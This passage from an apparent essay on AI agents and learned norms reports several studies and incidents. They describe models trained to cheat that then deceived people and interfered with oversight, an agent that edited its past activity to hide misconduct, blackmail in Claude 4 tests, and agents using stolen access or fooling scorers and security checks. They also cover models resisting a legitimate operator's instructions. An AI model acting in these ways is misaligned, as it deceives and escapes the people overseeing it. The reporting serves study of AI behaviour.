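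*Knowingly Wrong* cites earlier studies in which models that learned to cheat for rewards, including in a company's real training, became misaligned more broadly. When Wang's team rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks, it deceived people more and interfered more with attempts to oversee it, though it didn't become generally malicious.

AISI's incident is harder to classify. AISI says the agent was trying to complete its task and had not been explicitly told to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake also led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution, though agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. That suggests it expected people to object, but a model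 that thought it was playing a villain might have done the same.

Kutasov's team favour a gap in training as the explanation for Claude 4's behaviour in the blackmail tests. Nearly all of the model's training in good behaviour had consisted of conversations without tool use. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do. On this account, the norms it had learned for conversation did not carry over to tasks that involved using tools.

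### Norms that held

Accounts of incidents focus on agents that misbehaved, but most agents in OpenAI's test never joined the message board, and AISI found no unauthorised actions in 112 of its 122 runs. This is weaker evidence of good character than it sounds, because an agent that can solve its task honestly has no reason to cheat, and some of OpenAI's agents may never have found the board.

The agents that met the temptation and held back are more informative. One agent METR examined recognised the activity around Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another kept using stolen access but refused to restart or delete the company's machines because it thought this would be unethical. A third asked the other agents for permission to email a researcher and request private data. One of them objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the email was never sent.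 Learned norms evidently can restrain an agent under pressure, but they may apply very unevenly, since this objection to manipulation stopped agents that were already taking part in a break-in.

A model can also keep following a rule when its users would prefer it not to. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports that some of a model's decisions resist instructions from a legitimate operator, such as a business that has built a product on it, even though further training can easily damage the model's safety. In some conditions, fine-tuning strengthened this resistance. The paper calls alignment "selectively sticky". The resistance is useful when an operator asks for something harmful, but a model that follows a rule where it shouldn't has the same problem as a person who can't tell when to make an exception.

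### People break their own rules too

People often break norms they accept. Young American children say that people should share equally years before they do it themselves, and many adults who disapprove of lying still lie. A person who cheats because everyone else does might offer much the same excuse as the agent that pointed to its peers. Breaking a norm therefore doesn't prove that a person or an AI system never learned it or cared about it.

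But someone who breaks a norm usually has other motives too, including shame, which depends closely on what their neighbours would think. The agents in METR's records thought a great deal about fooling the scorer and automatic security checks, but only rarely about hiding from people. A human hacker in their position would probably have worried about colleagues, employers and the police. Perhaps the agents had no comparable concern for human opinion, or perhaps nothing in their situation made them think of people.

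People also don't usually lose their morals after a lapse in one area. A programmer whose boss makes her write careless code for a month may become a worse programmer, but she is unlikely to start recommending bank robbery. If she did, 200 harmless exercises would not be enough to reform her.

The number of people who know about a plan also affects whether anyone reports it. Suppose 1,200 people discovered a plan to attack a company, and each had only a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody would report it is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 6 in a million. Human groups benefit from the differences between their members, because one person with an unusually strong conscience is enough to get the plan reported. Agents running on the same model share whatever they failed to learn, and when they also read each other's messages, adding another thousand may barely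 increase the chance that one of them will report it.
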